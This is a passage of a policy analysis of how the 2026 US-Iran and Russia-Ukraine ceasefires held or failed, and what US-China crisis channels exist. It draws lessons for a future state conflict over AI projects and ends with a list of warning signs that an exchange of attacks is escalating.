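A private channel helped end the earlier exchanges, but there were many in 2026 too. Oman was mediating in February, and its foreign minister reported significant progress just before the attack. By December Qatar was talking to Iran's civilian leaders and the United Arab Emirates to the Revolutionary Guards, while Pakistan offered to host talks. On 3 December Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure they were giving Iran the same message, as Ravid (2026) reports in *Scoop*. A mediator can prevent a misunderstanding, but Washington and Tehran understood each other's demands fairly well and rejected them.

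A deal that leaves both sides room to claim success can also lead to new conflict. In June 2026 Netanyahu said the war had saved Israel from "nuclear annihilation", according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026), but American newspapers complained that the deal met none of the war's original aims. Vague wording had allowed Iran and the United States to sign. Iran promised only its "best efforts" to let ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, which it could present as a favour and Washington as a reopening. Within weeks they were fighting over what the promise meant.

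The expectation that another round would bring no gain lasted only until circumstances changed. After the bombing of June 2025, the United States had hit its main targets and Iran was running short of missile launchers. By the following February, Iran's enriched uranium was still unaccounted for, large protests had shaken the government, and another attack looked more promising. In July 2026, The Irish Times' *US-Iran military actions escalate, but a return to talks is likely* (2026) argued that neither side could achieve its maximal aims by escalating. Although this was a good reason to stop, the bombing continued for four more nights.

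The exchange then stopped without an agreement. After 13 nights the United States suspended its strikes, and a senior Iranian official said Iran would hold fire as long as the Americans did (Hafezi and Satter, 2026, *Iran will halt attacks as long as US maintains pause*). Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) mentions reports that a shortage of munitions was holding back American plans. If so, the United States paused partly to wait for supplies. The pause lasted about a month. By early September the United States had resumed its strikes and Iran was retaliating (Lee, Magdy and Amiri, 2026, *Trump turns to a dual economic and military approach*).

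Ending an exchange of attacks is easier than removing its cause. Open attacks between Iran and Israel stopped for over five months after April 2024, for more than seven after October 2024 and for eight after June 2025. None of these pauses settled what Iran could do with its nuclear programme. Similarly, if a state rebuilt its AI project, a rival that feared the project would have the same reason to attack as before.

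### The June memorandum and what became of it

An American official read the 14 points of the 17 June memorandum aloud to reporters. Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives a transcript.

| Subject | What the memorandum promised | State in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | An immediate and permanent end on all fronts, including Lebanon | The United States bombed Iran again from July; no lasting truce has replaced the memorandum |
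| American blockade | Removal within 30 days | In force again since July |
| Strait of Hormuz | Safe passage without charge for 60 days | Closed, according to Iran |
| Sanctions | No new ones during talks; an end to all of them under the final deal | The United States has added more |
| Reconstruction | A plan worth at least $300 billion | No final deal to put it into effect |
| Enriched uranium | At least dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision | No agreed procedure |
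| Final deal | Within 60 days, extendable by consent | The period ended on 17 August without one |

Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) cites Ali Azmaei, who commands the Revolutionary Guards' navy, as saying that five or six ships a day now pass through the strait, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. That is a fall of about 95%. The report also quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, who on 5 December called the memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations. In July, however, one of his deputies had said that Iran was carrying out none of its obligations because America had suspended its own, according to *Iran Declares Peace MOU Void* by streiff (2026), a commentator hostile to Tehran. The memorandum now serves as a list of demands, and neither government is carrying it out in full.

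One weakness was that the deal left the dispute that had led to war until last. Talks on uranium, enrichment and the end of sanctions could start only once the two sides had begun to carry out the terms on the fighting, the blockade, the strait, oil exports and frozen funds. A quarrel over shipping was therefore enough to stop the negotiators from resolving the main dispute. Israel was another weakness. It had fought the war, but AFP's *Vance Hails 'Good Foundation' For Iran Deal After Direct Talks* (2026) reports that its leaders had deep misgivings and insisted on keeping troops in southern Lebanon.

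The memorandum also called for a body to monitor compliance but left the details for later. When the fighting resumed, each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), and there was no agreed body to settle the dispute.

A deeper problem, according to RUSI's *The Peace That Was Not One*, is that each side wants the other to concede first. Trading concessions in small steps reduces the risk of going first. Suppose each government has to give up something worth 100 units. If one gives up everything at once and the other cheats, the first loses 100. If they trade in ten equal steps and stop at the first violation, neither can lose more than 10. Under the memorandum, the United States was to relax the blockade in this way, in proportion to the traffic Iran restored.

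That method works for shipping because anyone can count ships. Two AI powers could also trade visible steps, such as ending a chip embargo in stages. They could hardly do so with hidden access to each other's data centres, because if a government promises to remove a tenth of its malicious code, the victim cannot check how much remains.

By November, Trump preferred to keep up the blockade and economic pressure, with no end date, rather than start a new war or make a deal, according to *Trump swung between war and diplomacy — then chose a third way* (Ravid, 2026). Mojtaba Khamenei had ordered an end to this situation. His civilian officials took the order as permission to negotiate, but the Revolutionary Guards could take it as permission to attack. Washington expects time to weaken Iran, so a quiet month looks like success to Washington and slow defeat to Tehran. A leader whose AI project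 falls further behind during each week of a ceasefire would feel the same pressure to break it.

Qatar's prime minister has suggested bringing in China and European countries as guarantors, to ease Iran's fear that Trump would resume the war within months. In December Iran was still demanding an end to the blockade and sanctions before any meeting, and the Americans refused to make concessions to get one.

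### The energy ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine

Governments can also try to exempt one kind of target while continuing to attack others. On 11 October 2026, three days after Ukraine first hit a Yandex data centre, Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to an immediate "energy ceasefire". He gave no details, and Ukraine reported Russian attacks on energy sites afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026).

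Meduza's *Trump again says Russia and Ukraine agreed to an energy ceasefire* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials said they had no information about the truce. Kyiv nevertheless supported the idea. The next day Zelensky accused Russia of violating the truce, while the Kremlin said talks were still going on, according to The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing* (2026). If the talks were continuing, the two sides had not yet fully agreed to the ceasefire Trump had announced.

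The truce does not seem to have taken hold. Russia's own account of its strikes on 3 December included two electrical substations. Trump's announcement did not mention data centres, and both armies kept hitting them in the following days.

In an earlier truce, in March 2025, Russia and Ukraine accepted a 30-day pause in attacks on energy sites, and the Kremlin published a list of covered sites that included refineries, pipelines, power stations and dams. Each side still accused the other of repeated violations, and the pause lapsed. A similar truce for AI would also need a list, because a substation that supplies only a data centre could count as an energy site or as part of an AI project, and an attacker would choose whichever reading allowed the strike.

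### What exists between the United States and China

Washington and Beijing have several ways to talk in a crisis, though they built most of them for ships, aircraft and nuclear weapons.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Use after an attack on an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline, 1998, and defence hotline, 2008 | Direct calls | Either side could deny an attack or say that its reply is over |
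| Military agreements of 2014 | Notice of major activities; rules for encounters at sea and in the air | Could prevent a collision during the crisis, but say nothing about data centres |
| Cyber agreement, 2015 | A promise not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage | Might cover the theft of a company's model, but not sabotage |
| Official talks on AI, Geneva, 2024 | A meeting about the risks of AI | A precedent for contact between specialists |
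| Leaders' statement in Lima, 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Addresses one route to disaster, without binding either side by treaty |

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In 2001 the American ambassador struggled to reach Chinese officials in the first hours after the collision near Hainan, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders may want time to agree among themselves, or may think that easy access to a hotline encourages the United States to take risks.

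Direct contact has helped on other occasions. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. A government that suspected sabotage of a training run would need a similar call, but a general could not explain a numerical error. None of the arrangements in the table names engineers on each side who could compare evidence about a failed run. The United States and Russia came closer to this in 2013, when they agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to ask about suspicious cyber activity.

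The United States and China also have not agreed on which targets to exclude. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans and Chinese proposed that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. The norm is voluntary, and each state decides what counts as critical. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1972, when they promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's missiles. Washington and Beijing could make a similar but limited promise not to attack the systems they would need to end an exchange, such as the hotlines and the satellites that show what a strike destroyed. They could probably accept this more easily than a ban on attacking AI projects, because neither would have to trust the other's intentions about superintelligence.

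Finding a mediator between China and the United States would be harder than it was for Iran. Qatar hosts an American air base and talks regularly to Tehran, and Pakistan borders Iran and has close ties with Washington. Switzerland or Singapore could host Chinese and American officials and carry messages. But no third country could force either government to keep a promise, and many possible mediators depend on American chips, Chinese trade or both.

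The conditions that ended Iran's exchanges would also change in a conflict over AI. Iran could still fire its missiles at Al Udeid after advance notice let American forces evacuate, but advance notice of a cyberattack would let the defender block it. A state that retaliated by hacking could therefore give no useful warning, and would have to say afterwards that it had finished. Its own public might not see the attack, so leaders under pressure to respond might prefer a more visible and more dangerous form of retaliation.

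Both governments should find it easier to claim success. The attacker could say it had set its rival back by months and the victim could say it had lost only a day, because outsiders could not check either figure. But these claims would last only until one government released a new model that showed who was ahead. Forgiving an attack, or trading a pause for a pause as Iran and the United States did in July, becomes less attractive if the next release might decide the race.

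### Signs that an exchange is getting out of control

The number of weapons is a poor guide. Iran fired about 300 drones and missiles in April 2024, and the exchange ended with one small strike. These signs are more worrying:

- One side attacks again before the other has answered. The American strikes of July 2026 changed character on the second night.
- The targets spread to new regions, sectors or countries. That same week, according to Iran, the United States hit two bridges, and Iran attacked Jordan.
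- Officials stop saying when their reply will be over. The Revolutionary Guards said in July that their operation "continues", whereas Iran had declared its April 2024 attack finished.
- Leaders demand a change of government, or call the other side impossible to deal with. Trump called Iran's leaders "scum" on the day he declared the ceasefire over.
- Attacks do more harm than either side seems to have intended, and the attacker justifies the damage instead of explaining it.
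- Mediators lose contact, or one side demands major concessions before it will talk at all.
- An attack hits systems that leaders need for other purposes, such as nuclear warning or the crisis channel itself.

In a conflict over AI, an analyst should also watch for a move from damaging one training run to attacking chip factories or the people who build the models. Such attacks take years to recover from, and the victim may conclude that its rival wants to end its programme for good. Threats alone are weaker evidence of escalation. Azmaei promised to sink American ships on the same day that Araghchi said diplomacy was still possible, and a government may need to make threats for its audience at home so that it can offer talks abroad.
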